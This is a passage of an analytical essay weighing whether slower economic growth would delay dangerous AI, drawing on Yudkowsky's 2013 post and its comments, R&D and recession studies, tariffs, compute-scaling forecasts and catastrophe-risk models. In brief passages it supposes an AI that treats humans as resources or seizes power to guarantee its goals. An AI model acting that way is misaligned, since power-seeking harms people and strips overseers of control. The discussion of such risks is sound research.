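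People disagree on who counts as a safety researcher, so all these headcounts are rough. Olson's figure includes about 200 people at OpenAI, while the 2025 count of the field includes 15 technical safety staff and 10 governance staff there. The 2025 count also leaves out university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and it probably misses many groups in China. A researcher at one centre listed with ten technical staff thought the real number was about eighteen.

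Another measure is the share of computing power that goes to safety work. *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they divide up their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its own AI research computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company can't show a trend. The share also understates the effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports this caveat from Anthropic in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

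The slow-growth argument depends on who pays for safety work as well as how much of it there is. In 2013 the field was a small movement funded largely by donations, and it was reasonable to think it would spread at its own pace through a recession. A safety team inside an AI company shares a budget with the teams building the models. If the company gives safety a fixed share of its computing power, safety work rises and falls with AI work. A cut in that company's spending then slows both in the same proportion, and Dai's example fails. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discusses reserving resources for safety as one option.

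Automation strengthens this link. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while people supervised. As agents take over more safety research too, the amount done will depend less on how quickly people start to care about the problem and more on how much computing power people buy for it.

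## Does a weaker economy slow AI down?

The delays calculated from Wei Dai's example are all based on the assumption that AI work slows when the economy does. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post in 2013 doubted this.

### Doubts in 2013

Kawoomba, the first commenter on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that the argument is about technological growth, with economic growth only a stand-in. Kawoomba thought research was such a small part of world output that almost anything else could outweigh economic growth's effect on it. Kawoomba's example was a cold war between China and the United States, which would slow the economy but greatly speed up research on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for this to happen.

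Growth in AI spending has had little to do with growth in the economy. Investment in large training runs, the computations that produce AI models, rose by between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies spending by ten and the higher rate by about 10,000. An economy growing at 4% would by then be only a third larger than one growing at 1%. While AI takes a small share of the economy, growth in that share matters far more than growth in the economy. But the share can't rise for ever, so the size of the economy will matter more as AI spending nears the most that people are willing to devote to it.

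Another commenter recalled that the investor Peter Thiel saw the computer industry as the exception to the Great Stagnation. Decades of slow growth elsewhere had not stopped computers from improving, so continued slow growth might not slow AI either. The commenter acknowledged that a livelier economy could draw people and money away from AI, into building flying cars for instance, but thought this a weak argument because machine learning was already part of so many industries. A third commenter thought computing had so much momentum that only an extremely large downturn would slow AI.

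Kawoomba also expected governments to matter more than companies, since they had traditionally spent much more on research. But private companies now pay for most frontier AI, so a downturn would affect it mainly through their profits and investors.

### What recessions do to research

A firm has one good reason to do more research in a recession, because when sales are poor it loses less by moving people and money from current production to projects that will pay off later. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2008) presents a simple model of this choice, in which a firm's spending on equipment depends on its current sales, while its spending on research and development (R&D) depends on the sales it expects in the next period.

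Suppose sales are 100 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, and each kind of year has a 75% chance of being followed by another like it. Expected sales are then 95 after a good year and 85 after a bad one. If equipment and R&D are equally costly, R&D makes up 49% of investment in the good year and 52% in the bad year. Its share rises in the bad year even though the amount spent on it falls by about a tenth, so a rising share doesn't rule out slower research.

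A firm that has to borrow may not manage even this, because lenders judge it by its current earnings. Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. They counted a firm as short of credit if it had missed a payment to its suppliers in the previous year, because French banks must report missed payments and other banks then become less willing to lend to the firm. About 7% of firms missed one in a typical year. In downturns, R&D's share of investment rose at firms with good access to credit. It dropped sharply at firms short of credit, and did not rise by as much when their sales recovered. The published version of the study, *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), found that tight credit had this effect only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few physical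 assets to offer as security.

Startups are an extreme case, since most of them depend on outside finance. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, matched records of American venture capital deals to 2.68 million patents issued between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the money invested in them by 39%. The number of late-stage deals barely changed, and the estimate of the money invested in them was too uncertain to tell whether it fell.

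Patents from early-stage startups also changed in recessions. About 2% were among the most-cited 1%, compared with about 3% in normal times, and they drew on a narrower range of fields and cited less academic science. Howell and colleagues found no sign that individual startups became less inventive. Investors seem to have chosen safer new companies while saving money for companies they had already invested in. Startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession did not show this decline. The same pattern appeared in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when weekly early-stage deals fell 34% and late-stage deals held up much better.

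Howell and colleagues also describe corporate innovation as strongly procyclical, meaning it rises and falls with the economy. This seems to conflict with the French results for firms with good credit, but a patent count covers the whole economy's output of inventions, while the French study followed how individual firms divided their investment.

Recessions can nevertheless speed up the *use* of technology. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) uses nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare American cities that the Great Recession hit hard with cities it hit less hard. In a hard-hit city, advertisements became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education and experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer and analytical skills. Employers there also bought more personal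 computers. Most of the difference remained in 2015, by which time local job markets had largely recovered.

Hershbein and Kahn's explanation is that firms put off reorganising while business is good, because it would interrupt profitable work, and in a recession there is less of that work to interrupt. The firms that bought more equipment were also more likely to raise their skill requirements. Comparing cities can't show that the whole country adopted computers faster than it would have without a recession. But if businesses responded to the next recession by buying AI to save on wages, AI companies would earn more money to spend on new models.

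A recession would therefore probably hurt new AI laboratories with unusual ideas much more than Google or Microsoft. The effect on OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear. They are mature companies, which investors have tended to protect, but they need far more outside money than the startups in these studies did. Safety groups could also be vulnerable. One of Yudkowsky's commenters asked whether non-profits do especially badly in recessions. If they do, a recession could hurt safety research more than AI development.

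### The tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. Semiconductors were exempt from the start, but the finished servers in which AI companies buy most of their chips were not. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *The Impact of U.S. Tariffs on AI* that the tariffs would slow AI by making hardware harder to get. He wrote that tariffs on servers, networking and cooling equipment would raise the cost of data centres, and that tariffs on solar panels, wind turbines and other electrical equipment would make it harder to power them.

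Ng also saw some reasons for hope. Ideas and software would still cross borders untaxed, and companies could build data centres in other countries, since sending data costs little compared with processing it. Pressure to manufacture in the United States might help robotics slightly.

Others expected worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, predicted that the tariffs would cripple American AI. Technology companies had already lost much of their market value, which would make it harder for them to invest, and China seemed to be retaliating by restricting raw materials that AI hardware needs. (The idea that this might make the world safer soon became a joke among people who worry about AI.)

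Axios' *Why tariffs are kryptonite to the AI business* said that an AI slowdown, or even a crash, had become much more likely. Investors would wait instead of investing billions more, and a recession would leave startups with less time before their money ran out. Axios thought that Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta had enough cash to survive this but that the rest of the industry did not. Its best case for AI companies was that customers would automate to cut costs, much as employers in hard-hit cities had done after 2008.

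On 11 April, nine days after the announcement, the administration exempted servers, computers, smartphones and some other electronics. AI did not slump as predicted. Anthropic's spending on computing kept quadrupling each year, and Xinhua reported in November 2026 that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion.

In January 2026, the United States did introduce a 25% tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. It again exempted the hardware that American AI companies use most. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, explains that the exemption covered anything imported for American data centres, so importers paid hardly any of the tariff on the $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the country in the first half of the year. At the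 full rate, they would have paid about $36 billion.

The exemption may not last. The administration was due to finish a review of it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* describes plans for a wider tariff that could cover data-centre servers, with exemptions that depend on how much a company invests in American chipmaking. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that opposes the change, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that taxing data-centre hardware would cost the country about $180 billion a year.

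In November the United States proposed another set of tariffs on countries it accuses of producing too much. 안 (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* that semiconductors are exempt because Section 232 already covers them, and that an annex also exempts IT equipment, whatever its use.

Tariffs may still have affected AI. Nvidia's revenue might have more than doubled without them. Taxes on other equipment may have made data centres more expensive, and some projects may have gone ahead later or in other countries. Measuring the effect would require a similar group of AI companies that did not face the tariffs, and there isn't one. If chip factories were already selling every chip they could make, a modest tax would have changed the price of chips more than the number that AI companies received.

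The April 2025 tariffs were also a poor test of what a weak economy does to AI, because world output still grew by 3.5% that year. The commentators had expected the tariffs to hurt AI by making hardware more expensive and causing a slump, but exemptions limited the price increases and the slump did not happen.

The administration was willing to tax a great many imports and risk slower growth, but it repeatedly exempted the machines that AI depends on. A government that sees AI as a contest with China has a reason to protect AI from policies that hurt the rest of the economy. Slow growth caused by rivalry between states, as in Kawoomba's cold war, might therefore do little to slow AI, unless the rivalry also cuts off the supply of chips, as American export controls try to do to China.

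Even a tariff with no exemptions might delay AI only briefly. If a 25% tariff applied to all of a company's hardware, the same budget would buy 20% less. A company whose hardware budget quadruples every year, as Anthropic's has, would make up the difference in about two months. The delay would be longer if higher costs also led investors to stop increasing the budget.

### When AI drives the economy

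One of Yudkowsky's commenters suspected that he had cause and effect backwards, because technological growth tends to produce economic growth. AI now strengthens this objection, because a new data centre counts as investment in GDP as soon as a company builds it, before the models it runs have made anyone more productive.

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the size of this effect. A doubling of quarterly revenue to $115.8 billion adds about $235 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of world output, which is somewhat over $110 trillion, in a year when the IMF expects world growth of 3.0%. The estimate covers only one company and leaves out buildings and power supplies. But some of the increase may reflect higher prices, which real GDP excludes, and some of the money would otherwise have been spent on other things.

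The effect also varies from country to country. When an American company imports a server, the purchase adds to American investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import. Much of the immediate gain in GDP goes to the countries that make the chips and servers. The United States gains more directly from construction, American-made parts and whatever the finished data centre earns.

Slow growth and slow AI could therefore occur together even if the economy hadn't slowed AI. If investors lost faith in AI and data-centre construction stopped, GDP growth would fall *because* AI had slowed. Someone who learned only that the world economy would grow by 1% a year in the 2030s could reasonably conclude that AI was probably advancing slowly. But that wouldn't mean a government could slow AI by reducing growth in some other way, such as raising taxes on clothes. Yudkowsky asked whether worlds with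 1% growth have a better chance than worlds with 4%, and the answer could be yes even if holding back growth would do nothing for safety.

A recession that began in the AI industry would probably slow AI much more than one that began elsewhere, but it would also spread to other industries. Howell and colleagues cite research by Richard Townsend on the collapse of internet companies in the early 2000s. Venture capital firms that had invested heavily in information technology became more likely to stop funding their other companies, including biotechnology companies. After an AI crash, many unrelated fields could likewise lose funding because they shared investors with AI.

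### How much delay would less computing power cause?

The published estimates of delay start from computing power rather than GDP. Most measure AI ability by "time horizon", a metric developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) estimates how much two kinds of setback would change when a model reaches a one-month time horizon. Halving the time horizon once, with progress continuing at its old rate, would delay this by 0.6 years. If horizons took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years. A tariff that raises hardware prices once is like the first setback, and a lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power is like the second.

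Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how the growth of computing power and the growth of time horizons are connected. In their model, a system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. If *g* is the growth rate of computing power, the time horizon eventually grows at the rate

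γ(1 + λ/β)*g*

Here γ measures how much more a model can do when developers train it with more computing power but the same algorithms. The ratio λ/β measures how much the algorithms improve with extra experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so using ten times the computing power in training gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons.

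They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the computing power differs. A single value of γ fitted both families well, explaining about 91% of the variation once they allowed for differences between families and tests. They don't regard this as decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

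Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would have if the trend to 2025 had continued. If models must succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If each increase in computing power also brings a smaller gain than the last, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

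These dates are out of date. The forecast used METR's older finding that time horizons double every seven months. In November 2026, METR reported that they were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. A month of work is about 167 hours, so at that rate models would reach a one-month horizon in less than ten months, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecasts starts. If the growth rate of time horizons halved immediately, they would reach it in about 19 months, a delay of a little over nine months instead of four years.

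The model also leaves out the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say this follows from the model's assumption that computing power limits research on algorithms and that extra labour, from people or AI, can't make up for a shortage. Allowing for human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power still slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. But if AI agents can find much better algorithms using the chips companies already have, a shortage of new chips will cause a much shorter delay.

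Computing power may grow more slowly even in a healthy economy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. OpenAI's stock of computing power, worth over $15 billion at the time, was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips would come around 2030, but longer construction times would delay it until around 2035. A recession might delay it further, or have little effect if builders could not have worked faster in a healthy economy.

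These forecasts give some idea of how much a recession could delay AI, though none estimates how much it would reduce the growth of computing power. Suppose a recession halves the exponential growth rate for 18 months, so that OpenAI's computing power grows by 48% a year instead of 120%. If the growth of time horizons slows in proportion, AI makes nine months' progress in 18 months, a delay of nine months. Companies could shorten this delay by buying more chips than usual after the recession.

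Only a lasting slowdown could produce the twenty extra years Yudkowsky wanted. If a dangerous AI were five years away at the present rate, delaying it by twenty years would mean cutting the growth of computing power by 80%. For a company in OpenAI's position, growth would have to fall from 120% a year to about 17% and stay there for 25 years.

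## What else would slower growth change?

If slow growth delayed dangerous AI by twenty years, the world would spend those years exposed to wars, pandemics and other disasters unrelated to AI. People would also be poorer, and perhaps less willing to cooperate. Paul Christiano expected these effects, on balance, to favour growth.

### Fewer years, fewer wars

In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), Christiano wrote that he often heard academics, philanthropists and engineers argue that progress has made life much better in the past, so more of it will probably be very valuable. His earlier essay *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) gives a reason to doubt this: speeding everything up gets the world to the same place sooner, which matters little unless there is a reason to hurry.

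But growth speeds up some things more than others. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano wrote that it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as research, manufacturing, and improving schools and governments. It does not speed up ageing, disease or natural disasters. Wars, accidents and the depletion of resources do speed up, but by less than 1% for each 1% rise in economic activity. A faster-growing world therefore reaches any given level of technology after fewer earthquakes and wars. Christiano concluded that growth should do more good than harm as long as people are mostly trying to do good things.

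This effect could be large. In Wei Dai's example, the AI arrives after 69 years at 1% growth and after 40 years at 4%. If the chance of a world war were 0.5% a year in both economies, for illustration, the chance of a war before the AI arrived would be 29% in the slower economy and 18% in the faster one. Faster growth would have to raise the yearly chance to almost 0.9% to cancel that advantage.

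Christiano applied the same reasoning to education. People age at the same rate however fast the economy grows, so if everything became 1% more efficient, each person would get 1% more education in a lifetime.

Christiano (2013), in *The value of prosperity*, considers a 1% rise in everyone's real income and allows for two complications. Some bad events are by-products of production, so growth makes them happen sooner too, and what people pay for is not always good for everybody else. Both complications apply to unfriendly AI. Companies build AI because customers pay for it, and the catastrophe Yudkowsky feared would be a by-product. Christiano's general rule may therefore fail for AI even if it holds for most of the economy.

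### Yudkowsky asks for a scenario

Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the list of benefits. He wrote that more machines and factories help only as inputs to something else, and that computer science was one of the things they would help. He asked which of the other things would "save the world faster than computer science destroys it", and how. He wanted at least one concrete story, because people can check it for weak links.

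Christiano thought this was an odd way to reason, but he tried it. A team deciding whether to run an AI might correctly choose to wait. People comparing two research directions might be quicker to accept a good argument that one was safer. A competent government might help AI researchers coordinate, or pay for more safety work. War or the threat of social collapse would make all of this less likely, because people desperate to win a war will take more risks with AI.

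Yudkowsky asked how slightly faster growth would cause any of this. The team would face its decision at about the same level of science in either world, but people in the faster world would have had fewer years to think. He suggested imagining that the world had reached its 2013 level of development by 2003, and asking whether people would then be better or worse placed to build friendly AI.

The comparison holds wealth constant, so defenders of growth can't credit the 2003 world with better schools or laboratories. Christiano instead pointed out that its people had lived through ten fewer years in which a nuclear war might have started. Yudkowsky doubted that moderately lower growth leads to world wars. He also trusted decision-makers less, writing that "jaw-dropping stupidity" played a larger part in the history he had read than in Christiano's forecasts. Another commenter wondered if this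 was hindsight bias and asked which events Yudkowsky had in mind.

The two sides also disagreed about how slower growth would affect public attitudes. One commenter expected voters in a slowdown to accept riskier technology in the hope of restoring growth, and to ignore people who warned about AI. Yudkowsky replied that one could "just as easily argue" that slow growth would make people take technological pessimism seriously, while fast growth would make them reckless. The commenter answered that pessimists in a stagnant world would more likely be disappointed by technology than afraid of it. Someone else suggested that recklessness might even help, because if a company rushed out a robot that behaved badly but couldn't improve itself, the recall might persuade people to take AI safety seriously.

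### Does stagnation make societies less tolerant?

Carl Shulman, who studies risks from AI, offered some evidence in Facebook comments on Yudkowsky's question that another user reposted on LessWrong. Brian Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes him as writing that prosperity and rising incomes go with "more liberal postmaterialist values, stable democracy, and peace". Shulman cited the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman.

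In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, Friedman (2005) argues that people judge their progress against their own past and their parents' lives. When most people feel they are getting ahead, they become more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more committed to democracy. These attitudes weaken if most people have been stuck for ten or fifteen years, even in a rich country, but an ordinary recession is too short to have this effect.

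Much of his evidence comes from American attitudes to immigrants. Hostility to immigrants surged in the 1880s and 1890s, when most Americans were not getting ahead, and faded after 1900 as conditions improved. In the 1920s Congress passed strict quotas that discriminated against people from southern and eastern Europe. It abolished them in the prosperous 1960s, and hostility returned in the 1980s and early 1990s.

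If Friedman is right, people would probably handle AI worse in a world that had grown at 1% for decades than in one that had grown at 4%, provided most people shared in the growth. Most people may not share in it, though. Friedman noted that the median American income fell five years in a row up to 2004, in a fairly strong economy. If AI raises GDP mainly through data centres and profits while replacing workers, it won't give most people a sense of getting ahead.

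Friedman concludes that markets produce too little growth. Nobody can buy or sell the tolerance that growth encourages, so businesses and families ignore it when they decide how much to invest. Similarly, drivers pollute too much because they don't pay for the harm their exhaust does to others. Yudkowsky's argument implies that growth has a harmful side effect too, since people who speed it up have no financial reason to consider the lost years of safety research. Growth could have both side effects, and nobody has worked out which is larger.

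Friedman acknowledges that the Great Depression is the main exception in American history. Everybody knew they were not getting ahead, yet the country mostly became more generous and tolerant. When he presented his thesis in 2005, an audience member contrasted the Indian state of Gujarat, where incomes grew quickly alongside intense hostility to Muslims, with much poorer Bihar, which the questioner said had no such intolerance. Friedman replied that economics was never the only factor and that wars had often interrupted reform.

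He also predicted that China would begin to liberalise politically within his listeners' lifetimes if it kept growing at the same pace. China did grow fast for years, but its government became more repressive. His American evidence depends partly on how he classifies each period. He counts the 1920s as a time when most people's living standards stagnated, though many histories describe the decade as a boom.

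Very fast growth may also be disruptive. According to The American Interest (2006), the economist Mancur Olson wanted American policy to promote slow but steady improvement in poor countries rather than very fast growth. He thought divided societies could react to economic change in ways that looked irrational. Even CEPOS's *Why economic growth should be a priority for policymakers* (2025), from a Danish free-market think tank, says that most of the world's most desirable countries got that way without very rapid bursts of growth. One of Yudkowsky's commenters suspected the best rate lay between very slow and very fast.

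History News Network's *The Lack of Major Wars May Be Hurting Economic Growth* reproduces Tyler Cowen's argument that rich countries may be growing slowly partly because they have been at peace and expect to remain so. If so, slow growth would be a sign of peace and wouldn't make war more likely.

Tomasik raised a different objection, that the benefits Shulman described may come from being rich rather than from getting rich quickly. If AI arrives when the world reaches a certain GDP, a fast-growing world and a slow-growing one will be equally rich at that point, so the important difference is how wise each has become. Tomasik suspected that the slower one would be wiser, and compared it to a crystal, which has fewer defects if it grows slowly. If people in the Middle Ages had raced to the brink of general AI, he wrote, they would have got there without the centuries of political and moral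 learning that followed.

Friedman's theory gives a partial answer. Suppose AI arrives when the economy has doubled, and most people feel they are getting ahead only if growth is above 2%. A world growing at 4% would become more tolerant for the 18 years before AI arrived, while one growing at 1% would become less tolerant for 70 years. But if attitudes stayed the same during stagnation instead of getting worse, the longer wait would do no harm in this respect, and Tomasik's extra decades of learning would count in its favour. The Great Depression suggests that attitudes do not always get worse.

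Tomasik also saw a risk in waiting. Conditions were fairly good when he wrote, and a long delay might include another cold war. If slow growth helped cause that cold war, AI could arrive sooner, as Kawoomba's example suggests. But governments sometimes cut military spending in a downturn.

People can work on better institutions without speeding up growth. Shulman suggested forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts" to help governments respond to AI and other developments, though Tomasik warned that these might speed up technology too. One benefit of wealth may be harder to get without growth. Owen Cotton-Barratt expected a richer society to put a larger share of its people and money into long-term work such as AI safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) likewise considers how wealth could increase willingness to pay for safety.

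### The human cost

After 30 years, an economy growing at 4% a year is 3.2 times its original size, and one growing at 1% is 1.35 times its original size. If their populations are the same, people in the faster economy have about 2.4 times the income. World output per person is now roughly $13,000 a year, and would reach about $42,000 at 4% growth and $17,500 at 1%. Over the 30 years, the slower world would miss out on about 23 times what it now produces in a year.

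CEPOS, with some qualifications, credits growth with longer lives, better medicines, and more happiness and opportunity. The most basic gains go to people who are still poor. Friedman said in 2005 that for about three-quarters of the world's population, growth meant longer lives, fewer diseases, and a better chance of having plumbing and being able to read. He thought people in Portugal and South Korea were already as well off in these ways as Americans, on about half the income.

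Researchers disagree about whether growth still makes people in rich countries happier. In *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, Plant discusses evidence for the Easterlin paradox, which is that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people at any one time, but countries do not seem to become happier as they grow richer over the long run. He also considers the objection that the paradox does not apply to poor countries. If that objection is right, most of the harm from slow growth would fall on people outside the countries where companies are building advanced AI.

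One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought that growth in the poorest countries was good even if growth elsewhere was dangerous, because it adds almost nothing to world research. If countries producing 1% of world output raised their growth rate from 4% to 8%, world growth would initially rise by only 0.04 percentage points, and AI research by less. So someone who accepts Yudkowsky's whole argument can still support work to reduce poverty.

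There are exceptions over longer periods, such as China, which was poor in 1990 and is now a leading developer of AI. Another commenter thought that wider access to good food, computers and free time would lead to more innovation of every kind, including unfriendly AI. Poverty can also affect AI indirectly. A third commenter pointed out that slower growth delays the fall in birth rates that usually comes with wealth, leaving more people in poverty. A rich country that builds AI might then make worse decisions if it had a large, poor neighbour with a strong army.

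How much these costs matter depends partly on whose welfare counts. Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether "the travails of one planet" were distracting him from that planet's role in the future of whole galaxies. If a good future could last for billions of years, even a tiny improvement in its chances would outweigh decades of lost income. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the comparison is much closer. Unfriendly AI might kill them, but slow growth would certainly make them poorer and might not delay the AI by much.

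### The post-growth argument

"Post-growth" economists doubt that rich countries should aim for growth. They argue that economic activity uses too much energy and material, and that extra income does little for people who already have enough. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues apply this view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They think an economy devoted to endless growth is not aligned with human wellbeing, so AI developed in it is unlikely to be aligned either.

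They argue that developers such as Google and OpenAI compete for profit and market dominance, which rewards speed more than safety. They also worry that if developers in effect trained a very capable AI to pursue exponential growth, it might come to see humans as resources for its own expansion, much like the AI that turns everything into paperclips.

O'Neill and colleagues want AI to "satisfice" instead, meeting several minimum standards at once without taking any single goal to an extreme. They take the standards from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring represents people's basic needs and whose outer ring represents environmental limits. They also propose capping the energy or computing power that AI uses, and putting the main AI laboratories under non-profit, collective ownership. They suggest that countries develop AI together, on the model of CERN, the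 European physics laboratory, and they prefer AI tools that people control to agents that act on their own.

Yudkowsky's argument is about time, while O'Neill and colleagues are concerned with why people build AI and what they build it to do. A recession might allow more time, but companies would still chase growth, perhaps more desperately. A post-growth society might develop some kinds of AI quickly if its citizens thought them useful. Both arguments could support a cap on computing power, but a cap would slow AI directly, whatever happened to GDP.

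O'Neill and colleagues offer little direct evidence that a post-growth economy would produce safer AI. They show that many measures of AI progress and investment are growing faster than Moore's Law. They also compare 417 occupations and find that the jobs most exposed to automation were less satisfying and meaningful using 2013 data, but that this pattern weakens or reverses using 2023 data. This finding is a reason to worry about what AI will do to work. They don't compare how developers treat safety under different economic systems, which they would need to do to test their main claim.

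A critic could also question the step from an economy's goals to an AI's goals. Companies want profit, but they train language models to predict text, give answers that people rate highly and complete tasks, not to maximise GDP. Commercial pressure affects which tasks they choose and how carefully they test the result, but a non-profit laboratory using the same methods could make the same technical mistakes. Satisficing doesn't remove the problem either, since an AI told to make sure that everyone has enough might seize a lot of power to be certain of it.

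Ownership may matter less than rivalry. OpenAI began as a non-profit and still ended up in a race. The Soviet Union had no profit motive but built nuclear weapons because it feared the United States. If one country gave up growth on its own, it might leave frontier AI to others, which is presumably why O'Neill and colleagues want international development.

Two of Yudkowsky's commenters briefly debated this in 2013. One expected socialist economic policies to improve the chances of friendly AI, because they would weaken the incentive to develop dangerous technology and make it easier to fund work that earns no quick profit. The other worried that a fully socialist government might choose its AI scientists for loyalty and insist on building the party line into the AI. He also worried that even well-meaning people might insist on hard-coding the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The first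 commenter replied that a government project would not be much more dangerous than a private one unless the government also stopped everyone else from working on AI.

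## What do economic models of growth and catastrophe say?

Since 2019, economists have been developing a mathematical version of Christiano's argument that a slow-growing world goes through more wars before it reaches a given technology. In their best-known model, slowing all technology at once usually makes a catastrophe more likely in the long run. But the model depends on assumptions about safety work and governments, and Yudkowsky's argument conflicts with at least one of them.

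### Risk per year and risk per step

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, so the total risk grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids are a state risk, because a civilisation is exposed to them until it can deflect them. A step risk comes from making a particular change, and it ends when the change is complete. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call step risk "transition risk".

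They measure danger by the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. By "catastrophe" they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. For state risk, they assume that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk, *X*, is then a sum over the levels of technology that the world passes through:

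*X* = (hazard rate at level 1 × years at level 1) + (hazard rate at level 2 × years at level 2) + …

The chance of getting through all of them is *e*^(−*X*). If technology advances twice as fast, the world spends half as many years at each level, so *X* halves.

Suppose there are three levels, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.05% a year, and the world is safe once it has passed the third. The table compares a slow world, which spends 50 years at each level, with a fast one, which spends 25.

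| | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, *X* | 0.275 | 0.1375 |
| Chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Chance of catastrophe ever | 24% | 13% |

The fast world is more dangerous for the first 50 years because it reaches the dangerous second level sooner. At year 50, it is leaving that level as the slow world enters it, so anyone who compared only the first 50 years would wrongly conclude that growth had been a mistake.

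Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the sum as an integral, so that technology can advance smoothly. If *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) the hazard rate at that level and *Ȧ* the speed at which technology is advancing, then

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*

Speed appears only in the denominator, so raising it at any level lowers the total. The exception is when the hazard rate doesn't eventually fall towards zero, because *X* is then infinite and catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances.

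Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this model. A world that stayed at the first level for ever, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, would have a 63% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years and would almost certainly suffer one within five thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

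A recession followed by a full recovery has a different effect from permanently slower growth. The world spends longer at its present level of technology during the slump, then passes more quickly through the next levels during the recovery. If those later levels are more dangerous, the total risk falls. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique Ben Snodin wrote in consultation with Trammell and Alex Holness-Tofts, lists among the implications of Aschenbrenner's original model that a bust followed by a boom reduces risk, while the reverse order increases it. So even someone who accepts the case for growth could think an ordinary recession makes the world slightly safer.

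### When speed makes no difference, or does harm

Now suppose the danger comes from introducing new technologies. If the world introduces ten, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, it has an 82% chance of surviving them all, whether it introduces them over ten years or a hundred. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilisation, and drawing faster doesn't change what is in the urn. The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the same assumption in a 2016 model that treats research as a game of Russian roulette.

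Speed can also make each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies total risk by 2^(ζ−1). This halves the risk if ζ is 0 (pure state risk), leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, and doubles it if ζ is 2. A value above 1 means that running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. This could be true of AI if developers train a new model before they have understood the last one.

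The real world presumably has both kinds of risk. Suppose that at today's pace the total state risk is 0.1 and the total transition risk is 0.4, with ζ equal to 2. If technology advances at *s* times today's pace, then

*X* = 0.1/*s* + 0.4*s*

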